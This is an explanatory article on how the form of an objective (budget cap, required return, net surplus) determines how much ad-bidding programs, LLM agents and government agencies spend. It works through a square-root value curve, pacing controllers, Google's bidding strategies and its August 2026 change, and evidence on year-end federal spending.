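# How the form of an objective shapes how much a delegated agent spends

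## How an objective decides when an agent stops spending

In economics, a principal is a person or organisation that delegates a task and pays for the resources it uses. An agent is the person, firm or program that does the task and decides how much to spend on it. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defined the relationship as a contract under which the principal engages the agent to perform a service and delegates some decision-making authority. The paper was about company managers, but the same arrangement now covers programs that bid for advertising space and language-model agents, in which a language model works through a task step by step and calls tools such as a web search or a code editor. The principal gives the agent an objective, a statement of what counts as a good outcome, which largely determines when the agent stops spending.

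Google's bidding program bids on an advertiser's behalf in Google's auctions for advertising space. One strategy, Maximize conversions, seeks as many sales, sign-ups or other customer actions as the budget will buy. According to Google's *About Maximize conversions bidding*, this strategy tries to spend the whole average daily budget, so an advertiser who currently spends much less than the budget may see costs rise significantly. For advertisers who have a return in mind, Google suggests strategies that aim for an average cost per customer action or an average return on ad spend. Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget* puts the limit on any single day at twice the average for most campaigns, so an advertiser with an average daily budget of $100 could spend up to $200 in one day.

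A developer who gives a coding agent a token limit is doing something similar. (A token is a short piece of text, and AI companies usually charge by the token.) Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes two limits for its Claude models. A hard limit cuts off any single response that reaches it. A task budget covers the whole job and is only advisory. The model sees a running countdown and paces itself. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a developer asks for a security audit with a task budget of 100,000 tokens, and the agent delivers its report after using 19,000.

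Both of these agents have an allowance, which is the most each may spend in money, tokens, tool calls or steps. The bidding program aims to use up its allowance, while the coding agent finishes the job with four fifths left.

### Why the agent and the principal stop at different points

A shopkeeper who buys her own advertising gives something up with every dollar, but an agent spending her money gives up nothing unless its contract or objective makes the cost count against it. Mark Pauly described the best-known case in a 1968 comment on health insurance, which Cambridge University Press put online as *The economics of moral hazard* (2010). A person whose insurance covers all costs demands medical care "as though it had a zero price". Patients may understand that heavy use raises premiums, but a patient who holds back saves almost nothing, because the cost of each treatment falls mostly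 on the other policyholders.

Even a partial reduction in the agent's cost moves the stopping point. Jensen and Meckling consider a manager who owns 95 percent of a company and can spend its money on things he enjoys, such as a nicer office. Each dollar costs him only 95 cents, so he keeps spending until one more dollar brings him just 95 cents' worth of benefit. A sole owner would stop when one more dollar brought him a dollar's worth. The manager spends more as his share of the company falls.

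An agent can also stop too early. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) model an agent that pays for its own tokens and receives a share of the result's value. The agent stops when its share of the extra value from one more token equals the price of that token. Someone who kept all the value and paid all the cost would continue for longer. Sreenivas and Larson point out that if the principal pays by the token instead, the agent gains from long-winded answers and from overthinking simple problems.

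A bidding program with no interests of its own can follow its instructions exactly and still spend past the point where the advertiser would have stopped. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2023) models advertisers who may value each further click less than the one before, and may mind each further dollar more. They can't tell the program this. They can give it only a budget and a maximum bid, and it gets as much value as it can within those limits.

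### Value, average return and marginal return

To say where an agent stops, one needs to know what spending buys. The value curve, V(s), gives the value of the result when the agent has spent an amount s. Two quantities come from it:

- The average return is total value divided by total spending, V(s)/s.
- The marginal return is the extra value that the last unit of spending produced. For a smooth curve this is the slope, V′(s).

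One curve will serve as the running example, with value and spending both in dollars:

V(s) = 20√s

Its average return is 20/√s and its marginal return is 10/√s.

| Spending, s | Value, V(s) | Average return, V(s)/s | Marginal return, V′(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $100 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| $100 | $200 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| $225 | $300 | $1.33 | $0.67 |
| $400 | $400 | $1.00 | $0.50 |

At $400, total spending breaks even, but the last dollar brings in only 50 cents. Going from $225 to $400 costs $175 and adds $100 of value. Someone who looked only at the average return would not notice this loss.

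Average return stays above marginal return on any curve that starts at zero and has diminishing returns throughout. Each dollar produces less than the one before it, so the average over all the dollars spent is higher than the return on the latest one. In symbols, V(s) is the sum of all the marginal returns from 0 to s. Those before s are all larger than V′(s), so V(s) > s·V′(s), and therefore V(s)/s > V′(s).

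A farming example in CORE Econ's economics textbook unit, *Unit 1 Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits*, illustrates the gap. On a fixed area of land, 800 farmers produce 504,000 kilograms of grain, or 630 kilograms each. With 1,600 farmers, the harvest is 778,000 kilograms, or 486 each. The 800 extra farmers therefore added 274,000 kilograms, only about 343 each.

An entire industry can overspend. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) described American oil companies after the price rises of the 1970s. Their profits were high because the average productivity of their resources had risen, but marginal productivity had fallen. The companies still spent heavily on exploration and development, and estimates of the return ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. Jensen attributed this mostly to incentives rather than miscalculation.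 Growth gave managers more power and tended to raise their pay, so they preferred to reinvest the cash instead of returning it to shareholders.

The square-root curve belongs to a standard family, A·s^α with α between 0 and 1, which CORE Econ also uses for the output of labour. For this family, marginal return is always α times average return, so in the running example it is always half. Economists call α the elasticity of the curve. Cunningham, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) that this elasticity is lower for AI agents than for human workers, because agents tend either to do a task cheaply or to fail at it however much they spend. If he is right, returns to an AI agent's spending diminish faster than they would for a person doing the same work.

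Real curves may differ in two further ways. Sreenivas and Larson use a curve that levels off at a ceiling, because a model's accuracy on a set of problems stops improving at some point. The square-root curve has no ceiling, so it probably overstates the return on very high spending. Sreenivas and Larson also allow for a "burn-in" period, in which a reasoning model uses tokens before it can give any correct answers. Just after the burn-in, the marginal return is above the average return, so the average rises until the two are equal and then falls. A Macmillan economics textbook gives the same rule for workers and output. The claim that the average return always exceeds the marginal return is therefore false for tasks with a burn-in period.

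### The forms an objective can take

The table below lists six forms of objective. B is the budget cap, τ is the required return per dollar, K is the standard a result must meet, and P is the base distribution, the ordinary or trusted behaviour from which an agent might draw its actions.

| Objective in words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Get the best result within a budget | maximize V(s) subject to s ≤ B |
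| Get the best result while average return stays at or above a target | maximize V(s) subject to V(s)/s ≥ τ |
| Get the highest ratio of value to spending | maximize V(s)/s |
| Get the largest value minus cost | maximize V(s) − s |
| Accept a result that is good enough | accept any s with V(s) ≥ K |
| Choose at random from the better options | draw s from the top fraction q of P, ranked by V(s) |

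The target in the second row is called a ratio floor, and value minus cost is called the net surplus. Accepting a good-enough result is called satisficing, and an agent that chooses at random from the best fraction q of its options is called a quantilizer. A principal can also add a budget cap to any of the other forms.

The forms common in advertising differ mainly in where they put the cost. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, write the bidder's objective as value minus λ times payments, subject to a budget and a required return. In the notation used here, that is V(s) − λs. When λ is 0, the agent is a value maximizer, and cost enters only through the constraints. When λ is 1, it is a surplus maximizer, which auction papers call a utility maximizer, and every dollar spent is subtracted from the objective. Economists generally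 assume the surplus form. Unlike the value form, it requires the advertiser to put a money value on each click or sale, which Aggarwal and colleagues note many find difficult.

### Three causes of high spending

The table describes an agent that knows V(s). In practice, the agent has to estimate the curve as it works, and some tasks cost more than others. A large bill can therefore have one or more of three causes: the objective rewards spending, the agent misjudges what more spending will achieve, or the task requires that much spending.

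Some objectives reward spending directly. In the first half of 2026, several technology companies treated heavy AI use as a mark of a good employee, and Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded token use, as ABC News reported in *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). Amazon ranked its staff on a leaderboard by tokens used, according to Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*. Leaving agents running all night would have been a sensible response to that leaderboard. Amazon and Meta later dropped their leaderboards, and Uber capped each employee's token spending at $1,500 a month. Maximize conversions rewards spending only indirectly, by counting every extra sale in full, whatever the sale cost, as long as the budget lasts.

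An agent can also spend too much because it misjudges a task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight language models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues think this is probably because the models can't reliably recognise a hopeless task and give up. The expensive runs also involved far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. When the researchers ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. This suggests that extra spending may soon stop improving accuracy, but the more expensive runs only happened to cost more,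 so giving an agent permission to spend more could have a different effect.

People misjudge costs too. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) relays anecdotes of researchers who spent their research budgets alarmingly fast, and of one student who accidentally used up a whole course's tokens.

Spending also depends on how much a task really needs. In the same experiment by Bai and colleagues, the problem that used the most tokens took about seven million more on average than the one that used the fewest. Human judgments of difficulty were a weak guide to which problems would deserve the money. The rank correlation between experts' difficulty ratings and token use was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a professional less than 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average task in the over-an-hour group.

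Of these causes, only a reward for spending comes from the form of the objective. An agent whose objective is value minus cost can still overspend if it overestimates what the next dollar will bring, and a hard task can justify high spending under a well-chosen objective. High spending is therefore weak evidence about an agent's objective until the other causes have been ruled out. This applies to evidence from auctions, training experiments and agent benchmarks.

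A demonstration in *Budgets*, a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models (Avilla, 2026), shows how hard it is to separate the causes in a single case. Avilla asked an agent to write a brief on the market for software-monitoring tools and to keep researching until it was confident that the brief was complete. The platform paused the agent at 12 cents, above its 10-cent cap, because it enforces the cap only between requests to the model. The agent had made 11 tool calls and written nothing. Avilla raised the cap to $5, and the agent resumed and finished on its own at $1.83. The cap clearly caused the pause at 12 cents but not the stop at $1.83, where the instruction to reach confidence seems to have worked as a good-enough standard. But nobody can tell from this one run whether a sound brief needed $1.83 of research or whether the agent kept searching long after it had enough.

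In the data from Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of four runs by the same model on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as much. The task and instructions were the same in each run, so they can't explain the difference. To attribute a difference in spending to the form of the objective, an experimenter has to keep the model and task fixed, change only the objective, and repeat the comparison enough times to distinguish an effect from the variation between identical runs.

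## Maximizing results under a fixed budget

The simplest way to limit an agent's spending is to set a budget B and ask for the best result within it. The agent then chooses its spending s to maximize the value of the result, V(s), subject to s ≤ B. If more spending always adds some value, however little, and unspent money counts for nothing, the agent can keep improving its result until it reaches B, so it spends the whole budget.

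Cost affects the agent's decision only through the cap. The agent spends up to the cap even when returns diminish, because a tiny gain is still worth having when the money has no other use. In the running example, V(s) = 20√s, an agent with a cap of $225 spends all of it and produces $300 of value, for a net surplus of $75. With a cap of $900, the agent spends $900 and produces $600 of value, which is twice as much but leaves the principal with a net loss of $300.

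| Budget cap, and amount spent | Value | Net surplus | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $200 | $100 | $1.00 |
| $225 | $300 | $75 | $0.67 |
| $400 | $400 | $0 | $0.50 |
| $900 | $600 | −$300 | $0.33 |

The agent does its job equally well at every cap, so the surplus depends on which cap the principal chose. Choosing a good one takes some knowledge of the value curve, which the principal may have hoped to leave to the agent. The same problem arises when developers score a language-model agent only on whether it solves the task. They can train it with a penalty for exceeding a token budget, but that gives the agent no reason to save tokens below the budget.

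### The shadow price of a budget

The last column of the table gives the shadow price, the extra value from raising the cap by one dollar. An agent at its cap would spend the extra dollar, so the shadow price equals the marginal return at the cap, V′(B) = 10/√B. For example, raising the cap from $225 to $226 raises the value from $300 to about $300.67.

A charge on spending can have the same effect as a cap. Suppose an agent has no cap but must subtract μ from its score for every dollar it spends. It maximizes V(s) − μs and stops where V′(s) = μ. If μ is 67 cents, it stops at $225, as it would under a $225 cap. An agent with a $900 cap spends as much as one charged 33 cents per dollar. This implied charge, the shadow price, depends on the size of the budget and the shape of V, not on what the principal could have done with the money elsewhere. If the shadow price is below $1, the last dollar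 brought in less than a dollar and the cap is too high.

Most agents choose among separate purchases, not points on a smooth curve. *The Parity Ray Regularizer for Pacing in Auction Markets* (2021) describes a bidder who knows the value and price of every coming auction and can buy fractions of items. The bidder ranks the items by value per dollar and buys from the top of the list until the money runs out. The shadow price is then the value per dollar of the last purchase. A surplus maximizer also stops if it reaches an item that costs as much as it is worth, while a value maximizer keeps buying past that point.

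### How pacing works

Real bidders don't know which auctions are coming. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2017) points out that bidders who bid normally until their budget runs out may miss later chances to get the same value at a lower price. Advertising platforms therefore use pacing, which spreads a budget over a day or a campaign. According to *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (2026), a pacing system often combines a spending plan with a controller that raises or lowers bids to keep spending close to the plan.

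Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints*, describe a controller that works by estimating the shadow price. It divides the budget B by the number of rounds T to get a target for each round, ρ = B/T. After each round it compares its payment, p, with the target and updates its estimate:

new μ = old μ × exp(−η(ρ − p))

η sets the size of the adjustment. With a budget of $900 and 144 ten-minute rounds in a day, the target is $6.25 per round. If η is 0.01 and the program pays $10 in one round, μ rises by about 4 percent. If it pays $3, μ falls by about 3 percent. A bidder whose only constraint is its budget bids its value divided by μ, so a higher μ lowers its bids. The adjustments continue until spending matches the target. Balseiro and colleagues prove that the money does not run out much too early if the day's auctions all come from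 the same distribution. The number of auctions the bidder misses at the end grows no faster than the square root of the total.

A controller of this kind responds to underspending by accepting worse purchases. For example, the rule in *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026) divides the share of the budget that remains by the share of the time that remains, then divides the required value per dollar by that ratio. If three quarters of the money is left at the halfway point, the ratio is 1.5, so the required value per dollar falls by a third. The algorithm will then buy things it would have turned down if spending had been on schedule.

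Pacing can also serve a surplus maximizer, which counts spending differently from a value maximizer. In *Plan-Driven Adaptive Bidding for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Nonstationarity* (2025), a winning bid of x has an effective cost of (1 + μ)x, which is the money itself plus the shadow price of using up budget. A value maximizer counts only μx. When the budget is generous and μ is close to zero, the surplus maximizer still counts the full amount it spends, while the value maximizer treats money as nearly free and may bid far above what an item is worth. The controllers in *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics* can't bid above an item's value, because they multiply that value by a number no greater than one. Once that number reaches one, the bidder cannot bid any higher and may end the day with money left.

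Engineers often count full spending as a success. *A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads* (2026) measures pacing efficiency by the share of the budget that an algorithm spends. Every algorithm in its tests spent the whole budget, and two tended to run out before the end of the day. The tests tracked cost per video view separately, which is necessary because a bidder that skipped poor purchases would score worse on the spending measure.

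Google's Maximize conversions strategy closely follows the budget-only rule. A related strategy, Maximize conversion value, counts the value of customer actions instead of their number, using values such as sales revenue or profit margin that the advertiser supplies. According to Google's *About Maximize conversion value bidding*, this strategy also tries to spend the full daily budget if the advertiser sets no target return, and it can also significantly increase spending for advertisers who had been underspending.

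Suppose the advertiser in the running example has a $900 budget but has been spending only $100. After the switch, the program spends the full $900. Reported value triples from $200 to $600, but a $100 surplus becomes a $300 loss. Reporting profit margin instead of revenue would make the value figure more accurate, but the program still wouldn't subtract the cost of the ads from it. Google's page describes the strategy's design but gives no figures on how much spending usually rises.

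### When the agent leaves money unspent

An agent may stop below its cap if extra spending stops adding value. Suppose that in the running example, value stops rising once spending reaches $400. Under a $900 cap, the agent gets the same result by spending any amount from $400 to $900, so the objective does not determine where in that range it stops. To save the other $500, the principal has to tell the agent to choose the cheaper of two equal results. This instruction doesn't help if value keeps rising even slightly, because the agent will still spend the full $900 to get the small gain.

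A bidding program can also run out of opportunities. Once it wins every auction on its list, it gains nothing by bidding higher. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a higher bid doesn't even raise the price. This is one reason a platform can promise only to try to spend the full budget.

The result also changes if the agent values unspent money, perhaps because it can carry the money over to another task. If each unspent dollar is worth k to the agent, it maximizes V(s) + k(B − s) and stops where V′(s) = k, provided that point is below the cap. With a cap of $900 and k = 0.5, it spends $400 and keeps $500. The spending produces $400 of value and the unspent money is worth $250 to the agent, for a total of $650, compared with $600 if it spent everything. With k = 1 it stops at $100, as an agent that maximizes value minus cost would. Requiring the agent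 to return leftover money doesn't have this effect by itself, because k stays at zero unless the agent gets some credit for the money it returns.

### Year-end spending by US federal agencies

US federal agencies must commit most of their discretionary money by September 30, the end of the fiscal year, or return it to the Treasury. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, model an agency that divides a budget between two halves of the year. It doesn't know what needs will come up later, so it holds some money back in the first half. In the second half it spends everything left, because unspent money will soon be worthless to it. Liebman and Mahoney call spending wasteful when its marginal return is below the social cost of the funds. In the running example, if a dollar of funds costs society a dollar, spending is wasteful when the shadow price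 is below $1.

The model predicts that spending will surge at the end of the year and that its quality will fall. To test the first prediction, Liebman and Mahoney used records of nearly all federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, which covered 14.6 million purchases worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies did 8.7 percent of this spending in the last week of the year, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Spending spiked at every major agency. The spike was larger than average for building work, office furniture and information technology, which agencies can often buy at any time, and very small for fuel and weapons systems.

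A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that he got a call at 9 p.m. every September 30. The fiscal year had just ended on the East Coast, and the caller asked whether he could use some money in the three hours he had left. Contract records fit his account. On the last day of the fiscal year, spending on contracts under $100,000 was 75 percent higher in the Pacific time zone. There was no such increase for larger contracts or on the other days of the last week.

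An agency can plan good purchases in advance and make them if money is left, so a year-end spike in spending doesn't prove waste. Liebman and Mahoney therefore looked at the ratings of 686 major information technology projects with a total planned cost of $130 billion. The ratings run from 0 to 10 and combine cost, punctuality and an assessment by the agency's chief information officer. Projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating, depending on the controls used. The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), which summarizes the version published in its journal, reports odds at least 2.3 times higher.

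A few large, troubled projects account for part of the gap. Projects rated in the bottom two of five bands made up 48.7 percent of last-week spending, against 8.6 percent of spending in the rest of the year. When each project counts equally, the figures are 10.6 and 5.7 percent. The difference also comes from the information officers' assessments, since the separate scores for cost and punctuality did not drop significantly. Those two scores are less informative, though, because agencies can reset their targets after missing them.

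Liebman and Mahoney found a September drop in project quality of similar size when they compared projects from the same contracting office, where they could identify the office. They made this comparison to check whether the drop arose because officials who plan badly also leave their contracts until September. They could not tell how much of the drop came from low-priority projects and how much from staff having too little time for each contract.

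The Justice Department provides the best evidence that the expiry rule matters. Since 1992 it has had authority to move some unused money into a fund for information technology and related projects, where it remains available for up to five years. The department made 3.4 percent of its technology purchases in the last week of the fiscal year, compared with 12.1 percent at other agencies. For its other purchases, the figure was 9.3 percent, slightly above the 8.5 percent elsewhere. If the department were just better at planning, its other spending should have been smoother too. The evidence on quality is much weaker, because only one of the department's 15 rated projects began in the last week, though that project had the highest rating.

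Carrying money over helps only if the agency expects to keep it. If Congress cuts next year's budget by a dollar for every dollar saved, k is zero again and the agency spends everything. Liebman and Mahoney also argue against letting agencies keep half of what they save, because the agencies would still make some purchases worth less than they cost. In the running example, the agent with k = 0.5 likewise spent $400, although each dollar after the first $100 returned less than $1.

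Liebman and Mahoney estimate from simulations that, with full carry-over, Congress could give an agency 87 cents for every dollar it now provides and get the same value from the agency's spending. A two-month grace period would achieve roughly two thirds of that gain. These estimates assume that officials don't procrastinate. If they do, a deadline has a benefit that the simulations leave out, because it forces officials to finish work they would otherwise put off.

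### Bureaus that seek larger budgets

The agencies in Liebman and Mahoney's model take their budget as given. Niskanen's *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) instead assumes that the head of a government bureau tries to make the budget as large as possible, because pay, power and reputation all rise with it. The bureau offers the legislature a total amount of output for a total budget, and the legislature can accept or get nothing. The bureau can therefore ask for the full value of its output, as long as the budget covers its costs. In the running example, it would grow until it reached $400, where value equals cost, leaving no surplus.

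In Niskanen's numerical example, a competitive industry produces 100 units and gives consumers a surplus of 5,000. A bureau facing the same demand and costs produces about 167 units and leaves them no surplus. An auditor would find no waste, since the bureau makes every unit as cheaply as possible, but the last unit costs 158 to make and is worth only 33.

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, object that the legislature in Niskanen's model behaves strangely. It reveals the most it would pay for each level of output, lets the bureau choose, and does not try to get a good deal, whereas real legislatures make the final decision on budgets. When Miller and Moe added bargaining to the model, a budget-maximizing bureau did not necessarily produce too much. According to Weimer (2013), in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, Niskanen revised the model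 in 1975 so that officials also care about the gap between the budget and the lowest cost of doing the work, which they can use to make their jobs easier. Weimer describes the evidence for Niskanen's model as mixed, and it is much weaker than the evidence for a year-end rush to spend.

### When the principal wants the whole budget spent

Some principals have no use for leftover money. *Maximal Procurement under a Budget* (Immorlica, Wu and Lucier, 2024) gives the example of an altruist who has pledged a fixed sum to increase production of a vaccine during a shortage. A government agency may be in the same position if another body sets its budget and the agency can't use the money for anything else. With a budget of $900 and the running example's value curve, such a principal should want the agent to spend the full amount. The resulting net surplus of −$300 is not a loss to this principal,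 though it may be one to the donor or taxpayer who supplied the money.

Even then, the principal may do better by offering less than the full budget in some cases. Immorlica and colleagues study a principal who wants as much output as possible from a firm but doesn't know the firm's costs. The best contract offers the entire budget to any sufficiently efficient firm for one fixed amount of output. Less efficient firms get smaller payments for less output.

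A small example shows why, using a cost function from the slides for *Maximizing the Effect of Altruism* (Wu, Immorlica and Lucier, 2023). The budget is $500. Making x units costs an efficient firm x² dollars and an inefficient firm 2x² dollars, and the firm has a two-in-three chance of being efficient.

- **One offer for everyone.** The principal pays $500 for 15.8 units, the most that an inefficient firm could supply without losing money. Either type of firm accepts.
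- **Two offers.** The principal pays $500 for 20 units or $200 for 10 units. An efficient firm makes a profit of $100 either way, so it is willing to take the larger order. An inefficient firm breaks even on the smaller one.

The two offers produce 16.7 units on average, more than 15.8, even though $300 stays unspent whenever the firm is inefficient. The principal can't simply use that $300 to enlarge the smaller order. An efficient firm would then make more profit from the smaller order and choose it, unless the principal also cut the larger order below 20 units. With these costs, Wu and colleagues find that a single offer is best if the chance of an efficient firm is one half or less.

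Immorlica and colleagues then assume that the principal places some value on leftover money. As that value rises, the best contract demands more output from the firms that receive the full budget and less from the others. Wu and colleagues give the example of a climate fund that can also buy cheap carbon credits on the open market. This fund should require more from efficient firms before paying them the full amount, and should buy less from inefficient ones.

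## Maximizing results under a required rate of return

A budget cap limits spending regardless of what the money achieves. An advertiser who cares about the return can instead set a ratio floor, which keeps the average return at or above a target, τ. Google's Target ROAS strategy lets advertisers set a target return on ad spend, and its Target CPA strategy lets them set a target average cost per action, such as $10 per sale. The two are equivalent when every sale is worth the same amount. For example, if each sale is worth $20, a cost of $10 per sale is a return of $2 per dollar spent.

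In the running example, the agent meets its target as long as its average return, 20/√s, is at least τ, which means s ≤ 400/τ². It spends right up to that limit, as it would with a budget cap.

| Ratio floor, τ | Spending | Value | Net surplus | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | $400 | $0 | $0.50 |
| 1.33 | $225 | $300 | $75 | $0.67 |
| 2 | $100 | $200 | $100 | $1.00 |
| 4 | $25 | $100 | $75 | $2.00 |

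With a floor of 1, which sounds like an instruction not to lose money, the agent breaks even overall but loses money on every dollar after the first $100. Those losses use up the $100 surplus it had by then. With a floor of 4, the agent stops too early, at $25, when the next dollar would have brought in almost $2. A floor of 2 gives the largest surplus, but only because of the shape of this particular curve.

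The floor restricts the average return, not the marginal return, so on this curve the last dollar spent brings in only half the target.

Many advertisers set a budget as well as a target return. Aggarwal and colleagues note that a value maximizer usually spends until it reaches one of the two limits, unless it runs out of things to buy. With a target of 1 and a budget of $225, the agent in the running example reaches the budget limit first, with an average return of $1.33 per dollar, a third above the target.

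### Profitable purchases pay for unprofitable ones

Suppose a bidding program can buy 100 clicks at 40 cents each and another 100 at $1.40 each. Every click is worth $1 to the advertiser.

| Agent | Clicks | Cost | Value | Net surplus | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus maximizer | 100 | $40 | $100 | $60 | $2.50 |
| Value maximizer with a floor of 1 | 200 | $180 | $200 | $20 | $1.11 |

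The surplus maximizer buys only the cheap clicks, while the value maximizer buys the expensive ones too. The value maximizer loses $40 on the expensive clicks but makes $60 on the cheap ones, so its total return still meets the target.

At $1.11, the average return is still above the floor, so the program would buy more clicks if it could. Suppose 100 more become available at $2 each. Each loses a dollar and the program has a $20 surplus, so it buys 20 of them. This uses up the surplus and brings the total to 220 clicks for $220.

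A higher required return shrinks this cross-subsidy but may not end it. With a required return of 2, the program buys all the cheap clicks and can still buy 11 of the $1.40 clicks, for a total of 111 clicks for $55.40.

The cross-subsidy exists because the floor applies to the total. If the advertiser applied it to each purchase separately, the program would never pay more than v/τ for something worth v, and with a floor of 1 it would buy only the cheap clicks. An advertiser with several campaigns can give each its own floor. This stops a strong campaign from subsidizing a weak one, though high-return purchases can still subsidize low-return ones within each campaign.

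### The bid under a budget and a ratio floor

A bidding program has to turn these two limits into a bid for each auction. Aggarwal and colleagues derive the best bid for a truthful auction, meaning one in which bidders do best by bidding the most they are willing to pay. The second-price auction is the standard example.

Suppose the program knows the value v and the price p of every ad that will come up. For each ad, x is 1 if the program buys it and 0 if it doesn't. The program's problem is to

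maximize Σ x(v − λp)

subject to Σ xp ≤ B and Σ xv ≥ τ Σ xp

where λ is the weight on cost. Each constraint gets a multiplier, which measures how much the program's score would rise if the constraint were one dollar looser. The budget's multiplier is β. (This is the budget's shadow price, for which the pacing formulas used μ.) The ratio floor's multiplier is μ. A constraint that has no effect on the program's choices has a multiplier of zero.

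The next step is to add the room left under each constraint to the objective, weighted by its multiplier. This gives

Σ x[(1 + μ)v − (λ + β + μτ)p] + βB

Every ad now has its own term in the sum, so the program can decide on each one separately. It should buy an ad whenever the expression in square brackets is positive, which means whenever the price is below

b = v(1 + μ)/(λ + β + μτ)

In a second-price auction, where the program's own bid doesn't affect the price it pays, it can simply bid this amount. Aggarwal and colleagues express the target as the inverse, spending per dollar of value, but their formula gives the same bids.

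| Agent | Values in the formula | Bid |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus maximizer, neither limit binds | λ = 1, β = 0, μ = 0 | v |
| Surplus maximizer, budget binds | λ = 1, μ = 0 | v/(1 + β) |
| Value maximizer, budget binds | λ = 0, μ = 0 | v/β |
| Value maximizer, ratio floor binds | λ = 0, β = 0 | (v/τ)(1 + 1/μ) |
| Value maximizer, both bind | λ = 0 | v(1 + μ)/(β + μτ) |

The fourth row shows the cross-subsidy, since the bid is always higher than v/τ, the price at which a purchase would exactly meet the target by itself. In the example with clicks at three prices, the program stops partway through the $2 clicks, so its bid must be $2. With v = 1 and τ = 1, the formula gives 1 + 1/μ = 2, so μ = 1. This is correct because loosening the floor by one dollar would let the program buy one more $2 click, which is worth $1.

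If neither limit binds for a value maximizer, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no finite bid. This happened after it had bought all 200 clicks, when it would have paid almost any price for one more. A surplus maximizer never pays more than an ad is worth, so a floor of 1 never constrains it.

The program bids the same multiple of value for every ad, so it buys down to the same value per dollar in every channel. This is a sensible way to divide spending between channels such as search and video. Google's *Power More Conversions and Value through Cross-Channel Bid Optimization* advises advertisers to judge channels by marginal return, because averages can mislead. One channel might return $5 per dollar on average but only 80 cents on the last dollar, while another averages $2 but would return $1.50 on the next dollar. Moving money to the channel with the lower average would increase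 total value. But an advertiser who follows this advice still gives Google a target for the average return, so the program can divide the money well between channels and still spend too much in total.

In practice, programs estimate both multipliers as they go, as pacing systems do for the budget alone. A platform may use separate systems to control the budget and the return. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, running these systems one after the other without coordination can perform badly and break the constraints. They report that a little coordination brings results close to the best possible.

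The program must also predict what each ad is worth. In the running example, an agent that overestimates value by 25 percent uses a value curve of 25√s. With a floor of 1, it spends $625, expecting to break even. The true value is $500, so the advertiser loses $125 and the average return is 80 cents per dollar. Han, Gan and colleagues (2026) developed a correction for such errors in *Auto-Bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification*. They compare past predictions with the ads' actual value and use the errors to set an upper limit for the value of each new ad. The program then bids as if that limit were the true value, which can be higher or lower than the original prediction. They prove that the program gets close to the best achievable value and can miss the target only by a limited amount. It did better than earlier methods on data from Alibaba and another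 e-commerce platform. A floor that depends on predictions is still less strict than a budget cap, because the program has a record of what it has spent but may not get data on what the ads were worth until later.

### Google's change of August 2026

Until August 2026, Google campaigns with a target and a tight budget sometimes did much better than their targets, because Google's program responded to the tight budget by lowering its bids and bought cheaper clicks. The bid formula predicts this result. If the budget binds and the ratio floor doesn't, a value maximizer bids v/β and its average return exceeds the target.

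Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* describes a change, starting August 17, to campaigns that use a target and are short of budget. It covers search, shopping and several other campaign types. In Google's example, a campaign has a target of $10 per conversion (a sale or other customer action) but has been paying only $5. If the advertiser does nothing, the cost will move towards $10. To keep paying about $5, the advertiser has to lower the target to $5. *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google completed the rollout on August 27.

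For these campaigns, the target used to work as a floor on the return. It now works more like a thermostat setting, which the system tries to reach from above or below. In a notice to software developers, Google (2026) wrote that campaigns with a target would focus on achieving it "rather than maximizing volume by internally lowering bids" when budgets are tight. This departs from the model in the previous section. Aggarwal and colleagues, who wrote their survey at Google, define a target cost as the most that an advertiser will pay on average. A program that maximized conversions under that limit would not let its average cost per conversion rise from $5 to $10, because its budget would then buy fewer conversions.

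Google's example gives no volumes, but a daily budget of $100 would buy 20 conversions at $5 each and only 10 at $10 each. To get 20 again, the advertiser would have to spend $200. Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* states that the change will not directly increase spending, since budgets still apply. The advertiser could still get half as many conversions for the same money, and Google also encourages advertisers to raise budgets that are too tight.

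The clicks at 40 cents and $1.40 show why higher bids buy fewer clicks. Suppose the advertiser has a $40 budget and the two kinds of click come up in random order. If the program bids 50 cents, it buys all 100 of the 40-cent clicks. If it bids $1.50, it buys both kinds at an average of 90 cents and can afford only about 44 clicks.

Google made the change to make results more predictable. A campaign that beats its target on a small budget may do worse when the advertiser raises the budget, which Google considers confusing. The same thing happens in the running example. The table below compares a floor of 1 with a set point of 1, assuming the agent spends the whole cap and hits the set point exactly. The set-point figures are illustrative and were not measured from Google's program.

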